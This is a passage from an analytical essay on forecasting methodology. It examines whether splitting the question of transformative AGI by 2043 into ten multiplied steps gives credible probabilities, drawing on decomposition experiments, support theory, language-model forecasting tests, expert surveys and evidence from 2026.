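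He also argued that a probability needn't indicate how much the forecaster knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin you suspect is biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the 50% can ask the forecaster. He added that someone with no knowledge at all about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, though he thought nobody is really in that position. This rule gives different answers depending on whether the question is broken into steps. A person who knew nothing about AGI would give it 50% if asked directly, but only about 0.1% if she gave 50% to each of ten necessary steps and multiplied them.

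In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor largely accepted Alexander's defence in principle but objected to governments relying on such numbers. They thought a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a forecaster can justify a probability only with comparable past events, a trustworthy model or a record of success. They argued that forecasts of human extinction from AI have none of these, and called them "feelings dressed up as numbers". Officials then interpret the numbers according to their own feelings. Experts were bewildered when Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

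Narayanan and Kapoor were less critical of forecasts about AI milestones, which they considered more achievable if the forecaster defines the milestone clearly. So their argument doesn't rule out forecasting whether AGI will arrive by 2043. But one of their examples of a weak model combines the assumption that AGI would need roughly as much computing as a human brain with guesses about how much the brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for a wide range around the brain's computing, but they still started from it when estimating the lowest of their ten probabilities.

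They also noticed that the usual scoring rules reward a forecaster with a wide range of beliefs for reporting the average, although the median may be closer to what most people mean by her "true belief". For the forecaster who couldn't choose between the three columns, the average is 2.4% and the median is 0.4%. She could honestly give either figure to an official who didn't know to ask whether it was the average or the median.

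The reply on Doom Debates, a podcast about AI risk, was that Narayanan and Kapoor had misunderstood the basics of Bayesian reasoning. This seems unfair, since they had said that their objection was empirical. Aryeh Englander gave a better reply in the comments on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended policies that do some good even if the risk from AI is negligible. Englander agreed, but asked whether the policies shouldn't also do good if the risk is high, since an uncertain estimate could be too low as well as too high. His point also applies to AGI dates. If a product of guesses is too unreliable to justify restricting AI, a government shouldn't relax because another one came to 0.4%.

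Giving a range is a middle position between giving a single number and giving none. *Decision making with unreliable probabilities* (1983) proposed a theory in which a person holds a set of probabilities and also rates how reliable they are. Alexander dislikes demands for "meta-probabilities", which he says are well defined only in toy situations. But a range can show how far the answer moves when the inputs change by a stated amount, as the ranges around 0.4% do here, without assuming that AGI has a true probability to be discovered.

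Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. A commenter on Gary Marcus's newsletter, who was studying AI risk for a PhD, suggested first working out how high a probability would have to be to change what we do. Suppose a government would start an expensive retraining programme only if transformative AGI by 2043 were at least 20% likely. The whole range, from 0.004% to 6.7%, is below that threshold, so the government wouldn't need to narrow it. If it would start a cheaper programme at 1%, the threshold would fall inside the range, and the decision would depend on which figure was right. More evidence would then be most useful for the 16% estimate for running costs, which accounts for more than a quarter of the rise from 0.4% to 6.7% on a logarithmic scale.

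## Does splitting a question improve human judgement?

Most experiments on splitting questions use quantities the researchers can look up, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. One group guesses the answer directly, while another guesses the parts, which the researchers multiply together.

### Trousers, wheat and Argentine immigrants

For the main experiment in *Judgmental Decomposition*, Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong recruited 280 people through a newspaper at the University of Oregon. They randomly assigned people to guess directly or in parts, and collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. They measured errors as ratios, so a perfect guess has an error of 1, and a guess of half or double the true value has an error of 2.

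| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Typical error, direct | Typical error, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
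| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting the question improved the answers for five of the six large quantities, though only three of those gains were statistically significant. It made the answers worse for three of the four small quantities.

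MacGregor and Armstrong overstate the typical gain for large quantities when they describe it as roughly 20-fold. They subtracted one error from the other, so an improvement from 33.88 to 1.70 counts as 32.18, and the median of the six differences is 19.78. Dividing the errors instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold. For the small quantities, they report a median loss of 4.58, whereas dividing shows that the error grew to about one and a half times its original size.

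Splitting may help with large numbers because people have little feel for millions and billions. But it can introduce a large number that the direct question avoided. For example, people who guessed Argentine immigration directly were typically wrong by a factor of five. The split version included an estimate of the US population, which people typically got wrong by a factor of two, and the final answers were wrong by a factor of 47.

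MacGregor and Armstrong also reanalysed two earlier experiments. For six large quantities on which people's guesses differed widely, splitting cut the typical error from 99.3 to 3.0. For three large quantities in the other experiment, the error fell from 18.0 to 5.7. But for five smaller quantities on which people mostly agreed, such as the number of doctors, it rose from 1.8 to 2.3. The error fell for a sixth small quantity, and they concluded that splitting made no overall difference to the six smaller quantities.

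The date of AGI is very uncertain, but the probability of AGI by 2043 isn't extreme in this sense. The paper's example of an extreme probability is the 1 in 100 million chance that an American will die of botulism next year. Even 0.4% is far above that, and the contest judges' estimates of 10% to 45% are ordinary probabilities. On this measure, AGI by 2043 looks more like the questions where splitting made no difference to people's estimates or made them worse.

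Splitting a question also requires parts that are easier to judge than the whole. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, advises against splitting when they aren't. The cost of a robot body may well be easier to judge, because engineers can estimate it from motors and batteries. That's less plausible for the chance that regulation derails AGI in a world that has already passed five difficult steps.

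### Swapping one bias for another

Splitting the question made people in Oregon slightly less overconfident, but they were still badly overconfident. Those who guessed directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but 10.9% were. Those who guessed in parts expected 32.6%, but 9.0% were. The gap was 28 percentage points for direct guesses and about 24 for guesses in parts.

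Two 1993 experiments that asked people for full probability distributions reached different conclusions. In one, Hora, Dodd and Hora found that distributions built from parts were better calibrated than those estimated as a whole. According to *Judgmental Decomposition*, splitting also gave more accurate answers for three large quantities in that study, including a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii.

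In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) found that splitting questions did not significantly improve accuracy or calibration. People who judged quantities directly tended to guess too low, and the true value was often above their 99th percentile. People who split the questions tended to guess too high, and the true value was often below their 1st percentile.

One group in that experiment chose its own parts, another used parts that the researchers supplied, and neither did better than the other. This result gives little reason to expect that someone who dislikes Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list would do better with a list of her own.

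An estimate made by multiplying quantities can be too high or too low. With probabilities, adding another necessary step can only lower the product or leave it unchanged, because each probability is at most 1. If splitting the question replaces one bias with another in AGI forecasts, it is therefore likely to turn forecasts that are too high into ones that are too low.

Some evidence suggests that direct guesses start too high. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) reports that people often overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. In its first experiment, more experience with the separate events made people's estimates follow the true probabilities more closely, but they stayed too high. A forecaster who learns more about chips, robots and algorithms might therefore still overestimate the chance of getting all three.

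This is good evidence for letting arithmetic do the combining, provided the list and the conditional probabilities are sound.

The business students who judged 32 general knowledge questions also did better with splitting, and their task was closer to forecasting because they gave probabilities. But they weren't multiplying the probabilities of a list of necessary steps, which usually makes answers more extreme. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* attributes their improvement partly to the formula making their answers less extreme, as averages tend to be.

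### What people don't see on the list

A fault tree is a diagram that groups the ways something can go wrong into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested how a tree's layout affects people's estimates of why a car won't start.

Experienced mechanics saw a tree diagram of reasons a car might not start. It had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group saw the same tree with three branches missing.

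If the first group assigned 40 cars to those three branches, the second group should have added about 40 to "all other problems", but they added too few. Fischhoff and colleagues found that both students and mechanics made this mistake, so practical experience didn't prevent it. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations and found that the main problem was availability, meaning that people fail to count causes that don't come to mind.

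People also gave a branch more weight when the researchers split it into two, although the split added no new causes. Adding detail under each branch had only a small effect.

These effects can raise or lower an AGI forecast. Listing ten necessary steps shows readers ten ways the deadline could be missed, which should make failure seem more likely and lower the forecast. Readers will probably overlook anything the list omits, so their forecasts will be too high if it leaves out an obstacle, such as a shortage of training data, and too low if it leaves out a shortcut. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to add missing steps, but the mechanics' answers suggest that even experts may not notice what is missing.

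Listing more causes can also correct an oversight, as Kaufman argued. The result with the divided branch is more troubling because people changed their answers without learning anything new.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide the risk of derailment into five events and get a 38% chance of avoiding them all. Suppose a forecaster asked one combined question would have answered 60%. Replacing 38% with 60% raises the final estimate from 0.4% to 0.6%. Even a large effect from splitting the question therefore explains little of the gap between their forecast and the judges'.

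### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by saying that people judge descriptions of events, and that different descriptions of the same event can bring different amounts of evidence to mind. They call this evidence "support". The judged probability of A rather than B is

support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Suppose a forecaster has 1 unit of support for "AGI arrives by 2043" and 4 units for "AGI doesn't arrive by 2043", so she gives AGI a 20% chance. If we replace "doesn't arrive" with "computing stays too expensive, or robots aren't good enough, or war or regulation causes a delay", she might give the three descriptions support of 3, 2 and 1. Her probability for AGI then falls to 1/7, or 14%. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect.

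If we unpack success instead, she might have 1 unit of support for "today's methods are enough" and 1 for "somebody invents better ones". Her probability then rises to 2/6, or 33%, even though the facts about AI are the same in all three cases.

On this theory, the probabilities people give to the two answers to a yes-or-no question still add up to 100%, so a forecaster won't detect the effect by checking that her probabilities for "AGI by 2043" and "no AGI by 2043" are consistent. Tversky and Koehler found that the effect was weaker when people judged frequencies, so asking "in how many of 100 possible futures?" may help.

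Support theory applies most directly to someone who reads a list and then gives one overall estimate. In a ten-step forecast, the forecaster instead judges each step separately and multiplies the probabilities. The theory gives a reason to doubt the probabilities for the steps, but it doesn't predict how large the error in their product will be.

### Equal shares

The number of options listed can also affect people's answers. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) shows that people's probabilities lean towards an equal share for each option. If the two options are that a step happens or doesn't, an equal share is 50%. This could help explain Soares's rule of thumb that multiplying the probabilities of n steps tends to give an answer near 1 in 2ⁿ.

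*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a stated probability as a blend of the support for an event and a starting belief that all the options are equally likely. If the starting belief has a weight of 10%, a forecaster whose evidence supports 90% for a yes-or-no step will say 86%. Over ten such steps, this lowers the product from 35% to 22%.

This has little effect on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's total. If we assume the same 10% weight and remove it from all their numbers except the 16% and the 46%, which came from more detailed models, the total rises from 0.4% to 0.5%.

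A bias towards equal shares could matter more inside the model for running costs, which gives equal shares to ten bins for AGI's computing needs. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had divided the lowest bin into three and given all 12 bins equal shares, the 16% would have become 29%. Dividing the highest bin into three instead would have made it 13%. They may have chosen the bins because each seemed equally likely, in which case they would have changed the shares along with the bins. But if someone fills in equal shares out of uncertainty, the answer depends on how they divided the bins.

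### Tests on language models

Researchers can test language models on hundreds of forecasting questions without waiting for volunteers. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models answered 100 yes-or-no questions that would resolve in December 2024, after their training data ended.

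The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. Compared with simply asking for a probability, a prompt called "Event Decomposition" worsened the score by 0.007, and one based on Fermi estimates, which break a quantity into parts, worsened it by 0.008. A prompt that divided up time improved the score by 0.008. None of these differences was statistically significant.

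Event Decomposition didn't lower the models' forecasts either. They averaged 46.0%, compared with 45.3% for the plain question. But individual answers moved further from 50%, by an average of about three percentage points.

Prompts that asked for explicit reasoning about conditions did worse. One told the models to start with a probability and update it on specific information, which worsened the score by 0.030. A second study, which added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, tested a prompt written by superforecasters. The models had to give two or three related statements, estimate how likely the event would be if each were true, and then give a final answer. This worsened the score by 0.023. Both differences were significant in the main analysis.

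Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues got a better result with newer models in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). They had an AI agent write three to five informative subquestions for each of 500 questions about events in late 2025. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro used this material to answer the main questions. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

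Bosse and colleagues call the improvement significant, though the version with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of their random resamples, just short of the usual 95%. All of the improvement came from calibration, and the model became slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

Gemini received the smaller forecasts as extra information and could combine them in any way, so this wasn't a test of multiplying. It also had more research, some of it gathered two days later, so the subquestions may have helped just by providing more and newer facts. We can learn little about people from either experiment on models, because people get tired, forget things and may respond to a list differently.

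### How far the evidence reaches

In experiments on people, extra effort could also explain the improvement. Someone who splits a question usually thinks about it for longer, and might have improved just as much by spending that time on the whole question. A fair test would give the same time to people who split the question and people who don't. Those who split it might then do worse, because they would have to spend their time on parts that somebody else thought important.

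Sports betting seems to offer better evidence for multiplying, but bettors know more about the steps involved than AGI forecasters do. A team must win every match to win a knockout tournament, so a bettor can estimate its chance in each round and multiply. The bettor knows from the rules that every match is necessary and, as with Kaufman's conversion funnels, can use past results to help estimate the probabilities. AGI forecasters have to guess both which steps are necessary and how likely each one is.

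The experiments on quantities resemble AGI forecasting even less. A person guessing how much wheat the world grows can use what she already knows about bread and farms, and the researcher can check her answer the same day. None of these experiments asked people to imagine that several unlikely things had already happened and then judge how likely the next one was, which is the task Yudkowsky expects forecasters to fail at.

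A direct test would ask people to forecast yes-or-no questions about events a few months away, with a random half of the questions split into necessary steps. Four forecasters who spent 20 minutes on each question could produce 70 forecasts in about six hours. But if their Brier scores varied as much as GPT-4o's did, the difference between the two halves would have a margin of error of about 0.075, roughly eight times the improvement that Bosse and colleagues found. A benefit as small as theirs would almost certainly go undetected.

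## Can anyone be calibrated about AGI dates?

Forecasters could get results from a test like that within months, but they can't test AGI forecasts this way. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI is a one-time event that hasn't happened yet, so nobody has a record of predicting its date correctly.

Checking whether very low probabilities are calibrated takes an especially long record of forecasts. Suppose Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had given a 0.4% chance to each of 100 unrelated technologies, and none had arrived by its deadline. If the true chance had been 4% for each, all 100 would have failed only 2% of the time, so we could be fairly confident that 4% was too high. Ruling out 1% would take about 300 such failures. Nobody has a record like this for forecasts with deadlines 20 years away.

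### Ninety-five earlier predictions

Some of the dates people predicted for human-level AI have already passed. Armstrong and Sotala (2015) analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI and found that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. Sarma and colleagues add that most of the early predictions were informal and had vague targets. Such predictions can't be used to measure calibration, since someone who only names a year might be 50% or 90% sure of it.

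The same research suggests that people tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of the year in which they are asked. A forecaster who always says "in 20 years" isn't learning anything as time passes. Open Philanthropy's contest asked about a date 20 years ahead, in the middle of that range. Sarma and colleagues warn that the evidence for this pattern comes from a small set of predictions. Some groups' forecasts also haven't followed it. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date was about 50 years away in 2020 and about seven in early 2026.

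### Sanders's tournaments

A forecaster without a record on AGI may still have one on other subjects. Sanders came 15th in SciCast, a technology forecasting tournament with about 10,000 sign-ups, though most didn't stay active. In 2014 he was the best of about 1,000 people at forecasting US economic output on the prediction market Hypermind. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* lists these and several other good results. The most relevant may be his fourth place in a SciCast contest for conditional forecasts, because every probability after the first in the ten-step product is conditional.

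Allyn-Feuer's evidence is weaker. He lists predictions that he says came true, such as one from January 2020 that the new coronavirus had a "significant chance" of killing tens of millions of people. He also includes his purchase of an abandoned mansion in 2011, which he spent everything he had on and sold seven years later for five times the price. He admits that other predictions turned out badly. We can't judge his calibration from a list of successes, especially when "significant chance" could mean 10% or 60%.

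Christiano asked Sanders how similar the tournament questions were to a forecast of AGI. He doubted that multiplying the probabilities of ten steps would have worked on historical examples, but said that good results in practice would outweigh his theoretical objections. SciCast seemed to him by far the most relevant tournament.

Sanders's examples of the questions included how efficient a new kind of solar cell would become, whether Amazon would offer drone delivery by a certain date, and how far a paralysed person in a robotic exoskeleton would kick the ball at the opening of the World Cup in Brazil. Most of the questions covered months or a few years. He attributed his success to common sense, time and luck, and advised against putting much weight on it. He did think it showed that he could tell a 3% chance from a 30% chance. Christiano was willing to believe that Sanders was better calibrated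 on average than he himself was, but remained sceptical of this kind of decomposition.

Christiano's doubt seems reasonable. Someone who can tell 3% from 30% should do well on a single step such as cheap robots. But a question about solar cells doesn't test whether she raises her probabilities for later steps enough when she assumes that several earlier ones succeeded. She also gets feedback on it within a few years, unlike a question about 2043.

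### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Sanders also won about $4,200 in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose questions were closer to the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for it, including superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear war. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on those questions.

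They did worse on AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it most. Language models scored much higher than participants expected on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A general improvement in language models would raise all three scores, so these aren't three independent mistakes. Still, a good record on other questions didn't keep people from underestimating AI progress. Sanders reported his prize in 2023, two years before this analysis, so the prize doesn't show whether he made the same mistake.

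The institute's newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), produced a similar surprise in 2026. Participants forecast a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It tracks the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the record at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that more than seven months of the year were left.

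The panel also estimated when AI would manage eight-hour tasks on the same measure, with a median of 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Sarma and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI could complete with 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If the 80% measure grew at that pace from 3.1 hours, it would pass eight hours in early 2027.

Some forecasts have been much closer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that the median forecast was about right on two tests, one of mathematics and one of AI research, and fairly close on two others. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suspects that forecasters ignored the existing trend and reasoned instead that the test looked hard. AI Futures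 Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* similarly describes the 2025 forecasts as about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a forecaster would have done well by assuming that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. He found that his own forecasts, which critics had called hype, also underestimated progress.

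This record makes it harder to defend the 0.4% with tournament results, but it doesn't show that the figure is too low. AI companies train their models to do well on tests, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often become too easy within two years. A forecaster could underestimate every test score and still be right that cheap robots won't arrive until 2060.

A record on conditional questions would be more relevant, but skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones, as AI forecasting systems show. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best AI systems now equal or beat the top humans on ordinary questions. But in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what "if" required. Experts thought the systems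 were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions in late 2026. This is only weak evidence about Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, since AI systems may fail for reasons that don't apply to people.

No one knows whose AGI forecasts deserve the most weight, either. Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical basis for choosing between AI researchers, who know the technology, and superforecasters, who know how to forecast. The two groups still disagreed about the risks from AI after months of discussion in the 2022 tournament.

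### One survey, two dates

AI researchers have also given very different dates for almost the same event. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the questions as nearly identical to those in its 2022 survey. One asked about high-level machine intelligence, which the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Another asked about full automation of labour, the point when every occupation could be fully automated.

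An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Researchers should therefore have given about the same date for both. But their median dates in 2023 were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, and in 2022 they were 2060 and 2164.

Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires businesses to adopt the machines. But AI Impacts told people to "think feasibility, not adoption" when answering the question about machine intelligence, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the other question as asking when occupations become automatable, which also depends on what machines can do. The definition of machine intelligence excludes some tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, but that could hardly explain a difference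 of 69 years. The gap may arise because "every occupation" brings harder examples to mind than "every task", as support theory would predict.

The wording of the question could account for most of the spread in the contest judges' estimates. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037. Drawing a straight line from each of these points to the matching 50% date gives a probability by 2043 of roughly 42% for machine intelligence and 13% for full automation, close to the two ends of the judges' range.

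| Forecasters | Asked in | Target | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2022 | Machines can do every task | 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | Machines can do every occupation | 2164 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
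| LEAP superforecasters | 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | 2026 | AGI by the website's own criteria | About 2033 |

Metaculus sets an easier target than many definitions of AGI, which must partly explain its early date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, uses a different target, an AI so good at programming that a leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The project's dates became slightly earlier in 2026.

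The LEAP dates are easy to misread because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance and, if it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying those chances by 80% gives an overall chance of about 27% by 2043 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying medians.

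LEAP also defines AGI differently from the contest. Its AGI must do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, and it can cost up to five times as much as a person. It doesn't need a robot body, and it doesn't have to be used in millions of workplaces. If we remove the robot step and the chips and power step from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list, and raise their probability for running costs from 16% to 25% because the price limit is looser, the probability of AGI by 2043 comes to about 2%. The difference in definition explains some of their disagreement with the LEAP experts, but a gap of more than tenfold remains.

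The Forecasting Research Institute also had to correct how it reported an earlier LEAP question. It had asked what share of the panel would eventually choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030, and then presented the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. After readers objected, it reworded the result, as a commenter on its *Introducing LEAP* acknowledged. The two can differ. Someone who is certain that progress will fall on the border between moderate and rapid might still answer 50% for "rapid", because she expects half the panel to choose it.

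### The ten estimates in late 2026

We now have some evidence about the individual steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance that researchers would invent the necessary algorithms, and that now looks too low. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concludes from public evidence that the leading companies are close to handing all the execution of AI research, including most of the coding, to AI. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the code the company was adding to its codebase.

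*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidence beyond programming. Experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will complete most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

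Neither result proves that the algorithms for AGI exist. Mertens and colleagues counted work of "minimally sufficient quality" as a success, and they tested only tasks that a language model could attempt. Anthropic's figures are self-reported, and the share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much faster research is going. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

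It is also unclear what level of automation should change a sceptic's mind. In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues suggested that people with long timelines should reconsider them if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic later estimated that more than 90% of its research work was at or above "AI collaborates", level 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. Whether that meets the threshold depends on whether collaboration counts as substantial automation.

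The 40% for fast learning looks too low for office work. AI didn't need 20 years of practice to write most of Anthropic's code. But developers can often check a program by running it, so this is weak evidence about jobs such as Sanders's example of teaching children to swim.

The 16% for running costs also looks too low. By the paper's figures, computing equivalent to one human brain cost at least $250,000 an hour in 2023. In November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. For a hypothetical team of 1,000 people working eight-hour days, that is 45,600 agent hours a day, which would cost about $11 billion at $250,000 an hour and over $1 billion even with chips ten times better. The agents must therefore be using far less computing than the paper's estimate for a brain.

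The paper allowed for this by giving a 10% chance that AGI would need 1/100,000 of a brain or less. Today's agents still can't do everything a person can, and an agent's workday may produce less than a human's. But useful research assistants that cost so little make the most expensive of the paper's ten bins less plausible. Removing the four most expensive bins, as in the earlier correction, raises the 16% to 26%, and a reader who now trusts Cotra's estimate of the brain would raise it to as much as 66%.

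Recent investment is some reason to raise the 46% probability for chips and power. The paper expressed doubt that anyone would pay for the largest-scale production if the return was uncertain. According to Sarma and colleagues, companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta are already spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, although nobody knows what AGI would earn. They warn that some of this spending may reflect a fear of falling behind rather than a considered belief that AGI is near. The total also doesn't show whether factories could produce enough chips, because that depends on how many an AGI would need.

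None of this evidence tests the 60% estimate for robots. Mertens and colleagues studied text, METR's tasks involve software, and LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work.

The five derailment estimates are also untested. A new AI law doesn't show that the 70% for regulation was too high unless it delays AGI past 2043. Similarly, a company that stops training a model for a few weeks after a safety scare tells us little unless the pause has that effect. The table has rows for human regulation and for delay caused by AI itself, but none for companies that choose to slow down. If the technical steps are going faster than the paper expected, though, all five estimates should rise, because a delay is less likely to push AGI past 2043 when it is due well before then.

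Suppose, for illustration, that a reader responds to all this by raising her probabilities to 90% for algorithms, 60% for fast learning, 40% for running costs, and 60% for chips and power. With the other six unchanged, the product rises about sevenfold, from 0.4% to 2.9%, which is still below the judges' range. If she made all four steps certain, the product would be 23%. To go higher, she would have to change her mind about robots or derailment, where the evidence from 2026 is of little help.

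She could also update her overall estimate directly. Suppose she thinks the progress since 2023 was ten times as likely in worlds where AGI arrives by 2043 as in worlds where it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, someone who started at 0.4% should now be at about 4%, and someone who started at 45% should be at 89%.

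## What would a credible decomposition need?

A forecaster who wants to improve on the ten-step product will still have to guess, but she can avoid most of the mistakes described so far. The table lists ten things to do, roughly in the order she would do them.

| What to do | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Define the target so that a stranger could tell whether it has happened | People forecasting different events |
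| Check that AGI really requires each step | Leaving out alternative paths |
| Combine factors that can make up for each other | Ruling out futures that are weak in one area and strong in another |
| Name the common causes | Treating linked steps as separate |
| Judge each step from inside a world where the earlier ones happened | Using overall probabilities as conditional ones |
| Break down the opposite outcome too | Getting a low answer just by listing obstacles |
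| Give ranges | False precision |
| Write down a holistic estimate first, then reconcile it with the product | Accepting the product unchecked |
| Ask several people and publish each person's numbers | Relying on one person's outlook |
| Add questions that resolve within a few years | Learning nothing until 2043 |

### Before choosing any numbers

Open Philanthropy's contest asked about "something like" AI that can quickly and affordably learn nearly all valuable tasks, which leaves a lot undefined, including how much work the AI must do. To estimate how many chips AGI will need, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume it must do a tenth of the world's work, or the jobs of about 500 million people. If a hundredth were enough, running the AGIs would take a tenth as many chips, and the 46% estimate for chips and power would probably be too low. A better question would specify the tests an AI must pass,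 its price, how many jobs it must do, the deadline and who decides.

To check whether AGI requires a step, the forecaster can try to describe a future where AGI arrives without it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders began to do this for robots. The full title of that step ends "or robot bodies are not necessary for AGI to be transformative". But their 60% is only the chance that good enough robots exist. Someone who isn't sure that AGI needs robots should choose a number between 60% and 100%. If she sees a 20% chance that AGI could be transformative without robots, the step's probability is

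20% + 80% × 60% = 68%.

A forecaster should also combine steps when progress on one can make up for a lack of progress on another. Algorithms, learning speed and running costs all affect the cost of an hour of useful AI work, so she can forecast that cost directly. A better algorithm would then lower the cost whether it learns faster or needs fewer chips.

To account for causes that affect several steps, the forecaster can follow the example with fast and slow progress, where we multiplied the probabilities of the steps within each world and then averaged the two products. This only helps with causes she has thought of.

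*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar problem with forecasting disasters caused by AI. It divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those someone has imagined and those nobody has imagined. No one can give a probability to the last kind. The paper proposes that one group keep writing scenarios while insurers, working independently, estimate how likely and how costly each one is.

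AGI forecasters could divide the work in the same way. One group would describe ways AGI could arrive or be delayed, and another would supply the probabilities. This would make it harder for a sceptic to get a low probability by adding obstacles, or for an enthusiast to get a high one by adding shortcuts.

### Choosing the numbers

Judging a step from inside an imagined world is probably the hardest item in the table. Insurers have some practice at this. In 2024 a US government programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues quote the request, which specifies the street corner, the time (11 a.m. on a Tuesday), the amounts of TNT and radioactive caesium, and the wind. With those details, an insurer can look up which nearby buildings and workers it covers. A general question about the cost of a terrorist attack would be much harder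 to answer.

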